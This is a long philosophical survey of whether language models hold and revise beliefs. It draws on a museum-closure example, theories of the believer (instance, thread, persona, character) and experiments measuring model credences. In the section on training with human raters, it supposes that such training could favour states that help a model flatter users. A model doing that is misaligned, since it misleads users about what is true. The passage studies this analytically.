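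### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

Interpretationists need more than a single answer to attribute a belief. A model may say that the museum opens on Mondays because it believes so, because it wants to please the user, or because it says yes to everything. Suppose it then books a Monday visit, suggests the museum's café for lunch and advises the user to leave home by nine. After reading the notice that the museum is closed on Mondays, it moves the visit, cancels lunch and points out that a Monday train ticket is no longer needed. Attributing one belief before the notice and another after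 it is a simple way to predict all of this. The pattern takes time to appear, but it doesn't require anything inside the model to last.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution about the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Software agents built on language models start each session without memory of the last, so they do not build up a stable set of beliefs across sessions. Their goals come from the user's instructions. Slight changes in wording can also make a model behave very differently, and they consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea. One reply they suggest is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs. This would fit the museum case, which takes place within one conversation. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. The two museum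 answers would then be poor evidence of any belief.

Cappelen and Dever, whose position Millière and Buckner summarise, require less behavioural evidence for attributing beliefs. They argue that people regularly and literally describe models as answering questions, that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, and that we are therefore justified in attributing those as well. But someone who doubts that models have beliefs can reply that a model "answers" only in the loose sense that a calculator does.

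### Norms that apply at a single time

In 2015 the philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss each defended time-slice rationality, the view that what a person ought to believe at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. This view contradicts the objection that, even if a belief can be brief, responding rationally to evidence means comparing it with what one believed before. Moss adds that there are no further basic facts about rationality, so whether someone is rational over a lifetime derives from how they are at each moment.

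Hedden argues from an imagined case in which a machine scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds two exact copies elsewhere. If rationality required people to fit their new credences to their own old ones, the copies would first have to find out whether either of them was the traveller, and philosophers disagree about that. Hedden thinks the copies can form rational beliefs from the evidence they now have, without settling the dispute. On this view, one's own past opinions have the same standing as other people's, and are evidence if their source was reliable.

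Extending the view to the museum conversation implies that the model should treat its first answer much as it would treat the same sentence from another speaker. The second answer should depend only on how well the first answer, the notice and all the model's other evidence support each claim. A forward pass is well suited to this because it computes probabilities from the weights and the whole context at once.

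Time-slice rationality is a theory of what people ought to believe, while the persistence objection is about what counts as revising a belief, so the theory does not refute the objection. Someone who holds the objection could accept everything Hedden and Moss say and conclude that a model might believe the right thing at every moment without ever revising a belief. But they then have to explain why revision matters so much if a subject can respond perfectly to evidence without it.

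### Helton's argument from obligation to ability

Some philosophers do think that belief and revision are inseparable. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that a state counts as a belief only if its holder is able to revise it in response to counter-evidence. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone believes a claim and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, rationality obliges them to revise the belief.
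2. If rationality obliges someone to revise a mental state, they are able to do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. Therefore anyone who believes a claim and has such evidence against it is able to revise the belief.

The obligation in premise 1 is *prima facie*, which means other obligations can outweigh it without cancelling it. Perhaps a parent who sees footage of their child shoplifting morally ought to believe the child's denial, even though rationality still counts against believing it.

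One objection to premise 1 is that people cannot choose their beliefs and so cannot have obligations about them. Helton replies that we have obligations about emotions too. Someone who hurts a friend ought to feel remorse, not just pretend to, even though it is doubtful that anyone can feel remorse at will. In Helton's view, we can blame people for such failures because they reveal what those people care about. Failing to revise a belief can reveal that someone cares too little about truth. This defence makes premise 1 harder to extend to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model cares about anything.

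Premise 2 rests on examples of people who lack a skill. Someone who cannot read Chinese is not irrational for keeping a belief after looking at a Chinese text that proves it wrong, even if they could take lessons. Helton also considers someone partway through a long mathematical proof who has reached the limit of their mental capacity. They have all the evidence they need for the conclusion but no obligation to draw it.

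Only mechanisms and skills limit the obligation, not other mental states. The philosopher Sharon Ryan objected with the example of someone so fond of a friend that they cannot accept overwhelming evidence that the friend stole from them, though surely they still ought to. Helton agrees that they ought to, because affection is a mental state that keeps them from using an ability they have. Without it, they would revise the belief.

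The most awkward consequence of the argument concerns Sheryl, who learns from excellent evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. Flyers and friends tell her the market has moved to Sundays, and she even comes across it on a Sunday, but she still goes to the usual place every Friday. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, and that her view has become something else, such as an assumption or a pretence.

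On this account, the cyclist's momentary view about the car door can be a belief, while Sheryl's view is not one even though it lasts indefinitely. But duration still matters somewhat. For Helton, revising a state means weakening, suspending or eliminating it, and in an earlier version of the argument, the revision must be possible in the same subject who has the state. This seems to require that the state could still exist when the evidence arrived, though it need not actually last that long. A state that someone loses within a minute can be a belief if they would have dropped it on meeting contrary evidence during that minute.

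### Delusions and stubborn beliefs

Many people seem to keep beliefs regardless of the evidence. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, the philosopher Carolina Flores defends a requirement similar to Helton's and tests it on clinical delusions. Flores argues that the concept of belief helps people know when it is worth offering someone reasons, as opposed to pressuring or distracting them. When we call an attitude a belief, we convey that reasons could change it, which would be misleading if it changed only through some freak accident. But requiring it to change whenever anyone offers evidence would exclude many ordinary beliefs. Flores therefore requires a *capacity* to respond rationally to evidence, which other factors can *mask*, as padding keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

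Flores argues that delusions meet this requirement. Patients often work hard to avoid evidence against a delusion, which would be pointless if the evidence could not affect it. In successful cognitive behavioural therapy, patients examine such evidence and give the delusion up. Strange experiences, fear of the truth and difficulty in overriding biases can mask this capacity to respond to evidence for years. Helton makes a similar point about ordinary stubbornness, citing an experiment on attitudes to drugs that enhance mental performance. People chose to read arguments that supported their existing view, but they moderated that view when the researchers encouraged them to read an opposing argument.

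These examples show that a stubborn belief can still be revisable. They do not help with Sheryl, whose lesion has removed her ability to revise, and both philosophers have to accept that she lacks a belief. Helton argues that sincerely asserting something, acting on it and reasoning from it are not enough for belief, even together. Helton's evidence is Carolyn, a teenager in the novel *Uncle Vampire*, who talks, acts and reasons as if her uncle were a vampire. The fantasy helps her cope with his abuse. Helton thinks Carolyn does not really believe it, but this depends on reading her as also believing the truth about her uncle, and Sheryl has no such hidden belief. Flores mentions a weaker option, on which responsiveness to evidence is part of what makes a belief typical, and some untypical beliefs lack it. That seems to describe Sheryl more naturally.

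Flores also rejects Helton's premise 1. Animals have beliefs, but it makes little sense to say that they ought to revise those beliefs, or to blame them when they don't. Flores claims only that we can evaluate a belief by how well it responds to evidence. This version of the requirement is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't depend on whether a model can have obligations.

Bees and caterpillars illustrate the boundary. Bees appear to update a mental map of their surroundings after watching another bee's dance. Caterpillars climb trees by moving towards light, so if someone puts a lamp at the bottom, they climb down and starve. Flores adds that attitudes governed purely by association are not beliefs either, because they change only through repeated experience, whereas a single piece of evidence can change a belief. By this standard, a model's response to one closure notice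 resembles the bee's update more than the slow adjustment of weights in training does. A model that switched its answer after any long text would be closer to the caterpillar.

### Occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones

In reply to the worry that a model with frozen weights fails Helton's test, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a model can learn from its context. Their example is *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples before the real question. A model asked for Marie Curie's nationality will often do better if the prompt first gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi. They also cite Xie and colleagues (2021), who treated the examples as evidence about a hidden concept and compared the guesses of an ideal Bayesian with those of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 learned quickly from the examples, as a Bayesian would.

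On this basis, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that models may have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. The activations change in response to evidence, so they can include beliefs. The representations in the weights can guide what the model does, but they fail Helton's test because they do not change. Goldstein and Levinstein do not see it as a problem that the model retains nothing after the conversation, because people forget beliefs too.

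Few-shot learning is weak support for this reply. Helton's requirement is about giving up an existing belief when there is evidence against it, and the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi are not evidence against anything the model held about Curie. They may mainly show the model what kind of answer the user wants. The museum conversation is a better test because the notice contradicts the first answer. The reply therefore depends on how models respond to counter-evidence.

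If an occurrent belief lasts for one forward pass, it is gone before the user pastes in the notice, and the second answer expresses a new belief rather than a revised one. The cache could solve this problem, since it still holds the stored results of the first answer when the notice arrives. The notice doesn't erase those results, but Helton's definition only requires the old state to become weaker, which would happen if later forward passes stopped relying on it.

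The conclusion about the weights is more secure. Helton's comparison with language lessons suggests that the possibility of retraining does not give a model the present ability to revise what its weights contain. Helton explicitly extends the requirement to machines, and asks what a machine could revise with its own kind of mechanisms held fixed. The software that runs a conversation usually contains no training algorithm to count among those mechanisms, so the ability seems to be absent, and not just masked because the company has switched the algorithm off.

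Goldstein and Levinstein may nevertheless concede too much when they place dispositional representations only in the weights. Suppose that the user reads out the closure notice, spends twenty minutes asking about restaurants and then requests a plan for Monday. If the model leaves out the museum, the information remained available while the conversation was about something else. This fits philosophers' description of a dispositional belief, except that it ends with the conversation. The context and the cache can support such a state while the weights stay fixed, and further evidence can still change what the model would do. A model might therefore have short-lived dispositional beliefs as well as occurrent ones.

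### What a model's states are for

Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs are supposed to be true, while the states of a model trained on text alone are only supposed to match that text. This problem would remain even if the states lasted for years and responded to every piece of evidence.

One reply is that a model predicts text best if it represents the world accurately. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, but they hold that even an accurate representation of the world would serve only to match the text.

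In a variation on the museum example, suppose that a purely pre-trained model is given a forum thread in which one person writes that the museum opens on Mondays and another posts the closure notice. The model's task is to predict what comes next. People on forums often refuse to back down, so the best prediction may be that the first person insists the notice is wrong. The model would not be making a mistake by predicting this, though a believer who responded to the notice that way would be making one. Hofweber and colleagues similarly argue that there is no reason to demand consistency from a model trained only to match the text it learns from, because that text is full of contradictions, whereas people learn from a world that contains none.

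The chatbots people use have had further training. In a common method, human raters score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces higher-scoring answers. Hofweber and colleagues think this training can turn a model's states into beliefs if the raters reward truthfulness. They think the same could happen in a model connected to a camera, if what the camera shows affects the model's internal states in the right way. A third possibility is to train a model on text deliberately selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to do.

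Raters can reward only what looks true to them, and a similar doubt applies to cameras, which show only how things look. Hofweber and colleagues point out that similar doubts arise about human perception, so this objection may count against human beliefs too. But if raters also prefer answers that agree with them, training will favour states that help the model to flatter, and an answer that changes after the notice may serve either accuracy or flattery.

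Millière and Buckner warn against the *redescription fallacy*, the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. Hofweber and colleagues largely avoid it, since they discuss what a model's states are supposed to do and allow that later training can change this. Millière and Buckner also describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that supports the exemption. According to this argument, training on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factual accuracy, which gives those states the function of representing the world, so a model with the right training history needs no camera or body to represent it.

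That history does not depend on how long a state lasts. Giving a purely pre-trained model a permanent memory would not make truth the standard for its states. If training had made truth the standard for a fine-tuned chatbot's states, deleting its cache would not change that.

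## Whose belief would be revised?

A language model's two answers about the museum count as a revision only if the same subject gave both. If two subjects gave them, the subjects disagree, like Anna and Ben. It is not obvious what the subject would be, because a chatbot service does not have one part for each conversation in the way that there is one brain for each person. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and whether the museum conversation contains a revision depends on which one is right.

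| Candidate believer | Did it revise a belief? | If the conversation moves to another server | If another model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the network with its particular weights | No | No difference | A different believer answers |
| Hardware: the machine running the model | Perhaps, if one machine gave both answers | A different believer answers | A different believer answers |
| Virtual instance: the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever machines | Yes | The same believer, or a close copy | A different believer answers |
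| Thread: successive instances that share one conversation | Yes | The same believer | The same believer |
| Persona within an instance | Yes, if the persona stayed the same | As for the virtual instance | A different believer answers |
| Persona within a model, across all its conversations | Yes, but only in this conversation | No difference | A different believer answers |
| Character that emerges in the conversation | Yes | The same believer | The same believer, if the new model can play the character |

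Each "yes" assumes that the candidate has beliefs in the first place.

### Models and machines

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to neither an abstract model nor a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin report his three reasons for ruling out the model. The model is an abstract function, which could exist without anyone ever running it. It does not change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its beliefs and desires fits.

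The museum example illustrates the last two reasons. One user, who has pasted in the notice, may read that the museum is closed on Mondays while another, who has pasted in nothing, reads that it is open. The same weights produce both replies. If the model is the believer, it has at most a standing policy of giving one answer with the notice and another without it, and it has not switched opinions.

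A machine, unlike an abstract function, does change during the conversation. But a service may send the first question to a machine in New York and the second to one in Texas, and even one step of the computation often runs on several chips at once. A single chip may also process many conversations in parallel, producing "open" for one user and "closed" for another. For such cases, Beckmann and Butlin cite the philosopher Derek Shiller's suggestion to start from the pattern of activity that matters for having a mind and count whatever hardware carries it as the subject. Here, that pattern follows the conversation across machines.

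### Birch's argument that nobody is there throughout

Jonathan Birch draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same facts about servers. In his 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness, he points out that ten different data centres might handle the ten exchanges of one conversation. Each reply is a separate processing event, and he thinks only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss his data-centre example in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

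Birch thinks a persisting subject requires *psychological continuity*, meaning that later mental states depend on earlier ones in the right way. Derek Parfit's account doesn't require the subject to remember everything. A childhood fear of heights that someone has forgotten may still make them avoid ledges, and overlapping connections of this kind can link a person to a past they no longer recall. Birch thinks a transcript is too thin to provide such connections. He compares the case to a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient and can read the colleague's notes, which doesn't make the two doctors the same person.

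If Birch is right, the user only seems to be talking to someone who lasts from one answer to the next. He compares this illusion to a psychology film in which viewers see moving triangles as characters with goals. But he allows that a single forward pass might have a momentary mental state. So on his view, one brief believer could have believed that the museum was open, and a later one that it was closed. The later believer would be like Ben reading Anna's notes.

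Keeling and Street reply that the doctors are a poor comparison. The second doctor has different memories and habits of thought from the first, whereas two running copies of a model have identical weights and respond to the same text in the same way. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, it would be much more plausible that the first doctor's psychology had continued.

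Birch could limit his claim to conversations in which the copies are not identical, because the service sends hard questions to a larger model and easy ones to a smaller one. He also mentions *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router chooses among separately trained sub-networks, and says the router sends each query to the most suitable one. Keeling and Street concede that continuity would then be real in some conversations and illusory in others, which does not clearly favor either side.

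The point about sub-networks is weaker than that concession suggests. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the router chooses experts again for every token, within each block of the network. All tokens share the same attention layers, and every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream. The experts are therefore more like brain regions active at different moments than like a series of doctors.

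While the cache lasts, it provides a link besides the transcript, as the planned rhyme showed. When a service rebuilds the cache on a new server, the transcript is the only link. Birch's argument then depends on whether a copy that reconstructs someone's earlier states continues that person's mental life, and the distance between the data centres is irrelevant to that question.

### Instances and threads

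Chalmers's own candidate has to satisfy five requirements, which Beckmann and Butlin list. It should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs. It should persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the ones it appears to have, and form a single unified system. (Chalmers writes of *quasi-beliefs*, which leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs.)

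A virtual instance does fairly well on all five until the service changes models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. In the abstract of a talk on the paper, he describes the interlocutor as a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory and draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Each body has two streams of memory, and viewers naturally come to think of them as two people. A server that handles two conversations also has two separate streams of memory.

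*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical commentary on the paper, calls the search for the physical interlocutor reasonably interesting but ultimately a dead end. That may be true for a user who only wants a good answer, but the choice of candidate matters for belief revision because it determines whether there was one believer or two.

Suppose one model gives the first answer, and the service passes the conversation to another model when the user pastes in the notice. Beckmann and Butlin argue that, because the second model has to build its own cache, its mental states do not develop out of the first model's, if either has any. On their view, the new states replace the old ones all at once, for reasons unrelated to whether the old ones were true. They admit that brain surgery might conceivably replace a person's mental states in this way without killing the person,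 but in the model case they think it more natural to say that one mind has followed another.

A thread theorist can answer that the content "the museum opens on Mondays" passed from one model to the other in writing, just as Otto's notebook carries an address from one day to the next. But threads make it harder to tell whether evidence caused the change. If the second model's training data is more recent and already includes the Monday closure, it would have answered "closed" without the notice. The thread's answer would then have changed in the direction of the evidence, but only because the service switched models. An experimenter who attributes a revision to a thread therefore has to check what the new model would have answered without the notice.

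The problem is subtler if the model stays the same but the conversation moves to a new server when the user sends the notice. Beckmann and Butlin describe this case in two ways. Either the same virtual instance continues and the software rebuilds its internal states, or a new instance begins by repeating the old one's history. On the second description, the new instance may still seem to revise a belief, because it reconstructs the states behind the first answer and also takes in the notice.

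But the new server can process the whole transcript in parallel. The first answer still comes before the notice in the text, but there may be no moment when the new instance has processed the answer but not the notice. If revision is a change over time, the new instance may never have revised anything. To say that a revision took place, one has to adopt the first description or accept that revision requires only order in the text, not order in time. This problem doesn't arise if the server keeps the old cache, or receives a copy of it, and then processes the notice.

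### Choosing the believer by prediction

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists. In their 2025 work, as summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, they propose that the believer should be whichever part of the system has behaviour we can predict from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, and that we should divide the system no more finely than prediction requires.

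Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs to the instance. The model as a whole is too coarse a unit for predicting behaviour, because someone who knows only that "the model believes the museum opens on Mondays" will wrongly predict what it tells the user after the notice. Treating each forward pass as a separate believer would be too fine, since predicting every token would require a new set of beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman predict the instance's behaviour from general aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, together with any goals the prompt gives it. On this account, the museum instance first believes that the museum is open, then believes that it is closed, and wants to help throughout.

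Beckmann and Butlin object that these aims do not fit every conversation. People have written to Chalmers to say that a conscious being, which he calls "Aura", emerged after long exchanges with a chatbot. Researchers reproduced something similar by steering a conversation with Qwen 3 32B, an open model, towards the model's own experience. It gradually moved away from its usual assistant behaviour and claimed to be conscious, without being told to play that part. Anyone who still expected it to behave like the ordinary assistant would have predicted its replies poorly.

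### Personas as believers

Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* for a stable, recurring profile of dispositions that observers can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They think personas might be subjects because personas have a basis inside the network. In one experiment they describe, researchers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. In all three models, the largest difference among the roles separated assistant-like figures, such as a teacher or a librarian, from figures such as a ghost or a demon. When the researchers stopped a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end, the Aura behaviour disappeared.

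This evidence supports two views. According to the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from assistant to Aura contains two minds. According to the *model-persona view*, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona, wherever it appears. On this view, a user who lost an account and got the same model to produce Aura again would have found the same individual.

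Neither view has trouble with the simplest version of the museum example, because the assistant persona gives both answers. But suppose the user spends an hour between the two answers turning the assistant into Aura. Aura can still draw on everything in the cache, including the results behind the first answer. Beckmann and Butlin accept this as a real drawback of the instance-persona view, because Aura starts out already connected to another persona's mental life. When Aura reads the notice and says that the museum is closed, it is unclear whether Aura has given up its own belief or corrected the assistant's.

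People usually describe a comparable human case as a change in one person. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through the front of his brain. Acquaintances said that he was "no longer Gage", by which they meant that his character had changed. He kept his memories, and if he had later learned that a museum was closed, nobody would have said that a different person had learned it.

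Another problem is that the persona may be absent when the evidence arrives. Beckmann and Butlin measured how assistant-like Qwen's activations were while the model processed the user's messages. The values were nearly the same whether or not they held the model to the assistant persona during its own replies. This suggests that the persona is active only while the model is writing, and that the model uses the same internal direction to represent the user while it reads. The closure notice comes in a user's message, so if a persona exists only while it is active, it is absent when the model reads the notice.

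They propose a solution based on a second experiment. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and slightly altered only the cache entries for the model's own earlier turns. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a ghost in the machine every time with the original cache, but a language model every time with the altered one. The model seems to recover its persona from these entries, so the persona can be said to continue during the user's turn in the sense that the model is ready to return to it. The experiments are small and involve only one model, but they make it reasonable to say that the assistant was still there when the notice arrived.

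Revision is harder to explain on the model-persona view. Two users may be talking to the same persona at once, one pasting in the closure notice and the other a newer announcement of Monday openings. The same mind then believes both that the museum is closed on Mondays and that it is open. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many branches, and that branches with different experiences could have different beliefs, just as a person can at different times. This is coherent, but it means that when one branch revises a belief, the revision does not carry over to the others.

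The effect of a persona on what a model treats as true also seems to vary. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which the internal direction that separates true from false claims depended on the persona. In another, convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth largely intact, while training that made the model broadly malicious changed them more. A model playing Charles Darwin may therefore still represent the museum's hours as it did before, even if Darwin has never heard of the museum.

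### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street place the believer outside the network, in a *character* such as the assistant in a chat. They argue that a character emerges between the user and the model as each builds up a picture of the other and responds to it. In their view, a character is real and has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is part of the most efficient way to predict the conversation. They take this standard from Daniel Dennett, who held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail.

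They test the standard on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a subservient bard. Callum predicts what the queen will do from her desire for order at court, which works far better than studying Roberta's neurons would. Yet the queen has no mind, because Callum can predict the game equally well from what Roberta believes about the queen and her wish to keep playing. Roberta's and Callum's minds are enough to explain the game, and they also explain what happens when Roberta steps out of character to discuss the rules.

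A chatbot character would be in the same position if the model behind it had a mind of its own. Keeling and Street argue that it does not, because several models may contribute to one character, and because a trained chatbot often produces text that makes no psychological sense outside the format of a conversation with an assistant. They also reject the idea that the user imagines the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines a personality for his volleyball, Wilson. If the castaway's brother joined him on the island, nothing the ball did would bring their theories of Wilson into agreement. But a chatbot replies, so two users with different expectations about it can test them against its replies and come to agree.

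The character in the museum conversation would have revised its belief, and a change of server or model would make little difference. Keeling and Street require only that the character's later states build on its earlier ones. For example, an assistant scolded by the user for condescension might later apologise for it more readily. They compare the models behind a character to the series of men who take the name Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. The character continues as long as each successor can carry on its dispositions. It can survive a gradual drift in personality, but a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to overcome a model's training) may replace it with a new character.

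Keeling and Street exclude the queen partly because a theory about Roberta still works when the queen vanishes. A critic could use jailbreaks to make the same argument against the assistant, since a theory about the network and its training might predict the behavior of both the assistant and whatever replaces it. Keeling and Street can reply that no such theory yet predicts ordinary conversation as efficiently as talk of beliefs does. Whether the character has a mind then depends on how good the rival explanations are, and they accept this for simple cases. If a chatbot is told only "You are a pirate," we may not need to attribute beliefs to it to explain its pirate talk.

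They also argue only that characters plausibly have minds if interpretationism is true, without trying to show that it is. A representationalist can agree that the character is useful for prediction and still ask which internal representation is its belief about the museum.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Both Goldstein and Lederman's argument and Keeling and Street's depend on whether attributing beliefs to models predicts what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by checking whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a credence, could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case.

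The model judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, it read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

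The model answered 16 prompts about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked it to choose among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes, stated in three forms. Someone maximising the expected result would make the same choice in all three. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, to decide whether to take a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise, or to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

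Write z for the hidden credence. For each yes-or-no prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes to prompt j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). They estimate α and β separately for each prompt, and these stay the same for every case, while z varies from case to case. Because β must be positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β sets the credence at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a larger β makes the switch sharper. If that point is 0.2 and β is 4, a credence of 0.1 gives about a 4% chance of "yes" and a credence of 0.3 gives about 90%. The probabilities that the model states in words should scatter around z itself.

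The test works only if the formula is simple. With a complicated enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour, so a good fit would not be evidence of belief. Versions with more flexible curves, or with two hidden numbers, predicted no better than the simple one.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. One of their measures, the *concordance index*, is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, tended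 to say yes more often as its inferred credence rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

Wording also affected weaker models' decisions, and they often needed a higher credence before acting when the choice was presented as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. The formula also predicted these models well when Smolin and Wilder applied it to a domain or form of decision they had not used to fit it.

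For capable models, interpretationists have the kind of evidence they need, at least for one-off yes-or-no decisions. But it is less clear whose belief z measures. Smolin and Wilder gave the model each prompt separately, so on the virtual instance view the 16 answers about a patient came from 16 instances, and z describes what those instances had in common after reading the same details.

### What branches of one model share

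Smolin and Wilder investigated this further by making copies of the same model diverge. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain. Each model first reasoned about each case in writing five independent times, without being told to settle on a number. Smolin and Wilder then drew five separate answers about the probability of the outcome from each piece of reasoning, which produced 25 stated probabilities per case.

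Shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case. If beliefs belonged only to the model, answers that followed the same reasoning should have been no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. In a larger version with 20 pieces of reasoning per case and all 16 prompts, other answers from the same branch generally predicted an answer better than answers from a different branch did, though those still predicted it better than chance. Instances of one model start with much in common, presumably from training, and can then form different views as each works through the problem.

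The figure of one half is a share of the variation, so it does not measure how far apart the branches were. If all 25 probabilities for a patient lay between 0.10 and 0.14, shared reasoning could explain half of that variation even though the branches did not seriously disagree. The branches also received the same evidence and diverged by chance, so the test shows that instances can differ in credence, but not that new information made any of them revise it.

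The test also defines an instance as a model together with a text, so two answers that continue the same reasoning count as coming from one instance even if the software computed them separately. Because the model never changed midway, the results cannot be evidence for virtual instances over threads.

Smolin and Wilder say they have not decisively settled which entity has the beliefs. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that any of this is belief, and they leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Their method would still be useful to such a sceptic because it can measure how closely any two candidate entities agree before and after one of them receives new information.

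## Do models change their answers in response to evidence?

Whichever candidate is the believer, an experimenter has to measure its belief before and after it receives the evidence. The simplest method is to ask for a plain answer, but this doesn't show changes too small to reverse the answer. A model whose credence in "open" fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would answer "open" both times.

### From answers to credences

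Hofweber and colleagues propose a finer measure, based on next-token probabilities. When a model has just read "Is it the case that the museum opens on Mondays?", it gives every possible reply some probability. Write as(p) for the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and ds(p) for the total probability of replies that disagree. The model's credence in p is then

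cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Their definition uses the bare question, but an experimenter can also put the closure notice in front of it. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Reply | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Other replies that agree | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Other replies that disagree | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.10 |
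| Credence that it opens on Mondays | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 | 0.16 / 0.90 = 0.18 |

The formula leaves out replies that neither agree nor disagree. If it counted them, a model that often advised people to check the website would seem to doubt that the museum opens. Experimenters can also count only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.82 without the notice and 0.18 with it. Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure" because these describe the model's confidence, and so ought to match its credence rather than help define it.

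The formula does not guarantee coherent credences. A model might have a credence of 0.80 that the museum opens on Mondays and, when asked separately, 0.35 that it is closed that day. Hofweber and colleagues would consider this a failure of the model's rationality rather than a flaw in the measure. They also limit the measure to *revealed belief*, the belief that shows in a model's answers, so it fails for a model that says the opposite of what it believes.

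An experimenter can instead ask the model to state a probability, which works even when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private. But a stated probability may not be a credence, since believing very strongly that Paris is in France differs from believing that there is a 99% chance it is. The two measures can also disagree. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that could answer a multiple-choice question correctly although its next-token probabilities did not reflect the same information. Smolin and Wilder's more recent results suggest that the problem is smaller in the strongest models, whose stated probabilities predict their decisions well.

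Hofweber and colleagues themselves doubt that the Bayesian rule for revising beliefs applies to present models. They argue that people get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others in communication, and that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Their argument is a weak reason to exclude the museum conversation, because the user passes on a notice much as one person might to another. An experiment can investigate whether the model treats the notice as evidence.

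### Belief-R and later benchmarks

*Belief Revision* introduced a set of test questions called Belief-R, which it adapted from a 1989 psychology experiment by Ruth Byrne. One item begins with two premises to this effect:

- If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to write.

The model should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then receives another premise and chooses among "she will", "she will not" and "she may or may not".

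| Added premise | Expected answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the library stays open, she will study late there | She may or may not | The library might be closed |
| If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library | She will | Textbooks are only another reason to go |

Belief-R contains 1,074 questions that call for a changed answer and 670 that call for the same answer. Language models wrote the premises from a database of everyday causes and effects, and human annotators voted on how each added premise affected the conclusion. The roughly 30 models tested generally did poorly. Models that did better on questions calling for a changed answer tended to do worse on the others, and more elaborate prompts did not help much. A model that changed its answers more readily regardless of the evidence would produce the same pattern, so a benchmark needs both kinds of question.

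The expected answers are open to dispute, however. The task is to say what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true. In classical logic, the essay premises still imply that she will study late, even with an added premise about opening hours. Byrne's participants mostly answered otherwise because they took the new premise as a hint that the library might close. A model that answers "she will" may have missed the hint or followed the instructions more literally than people do.

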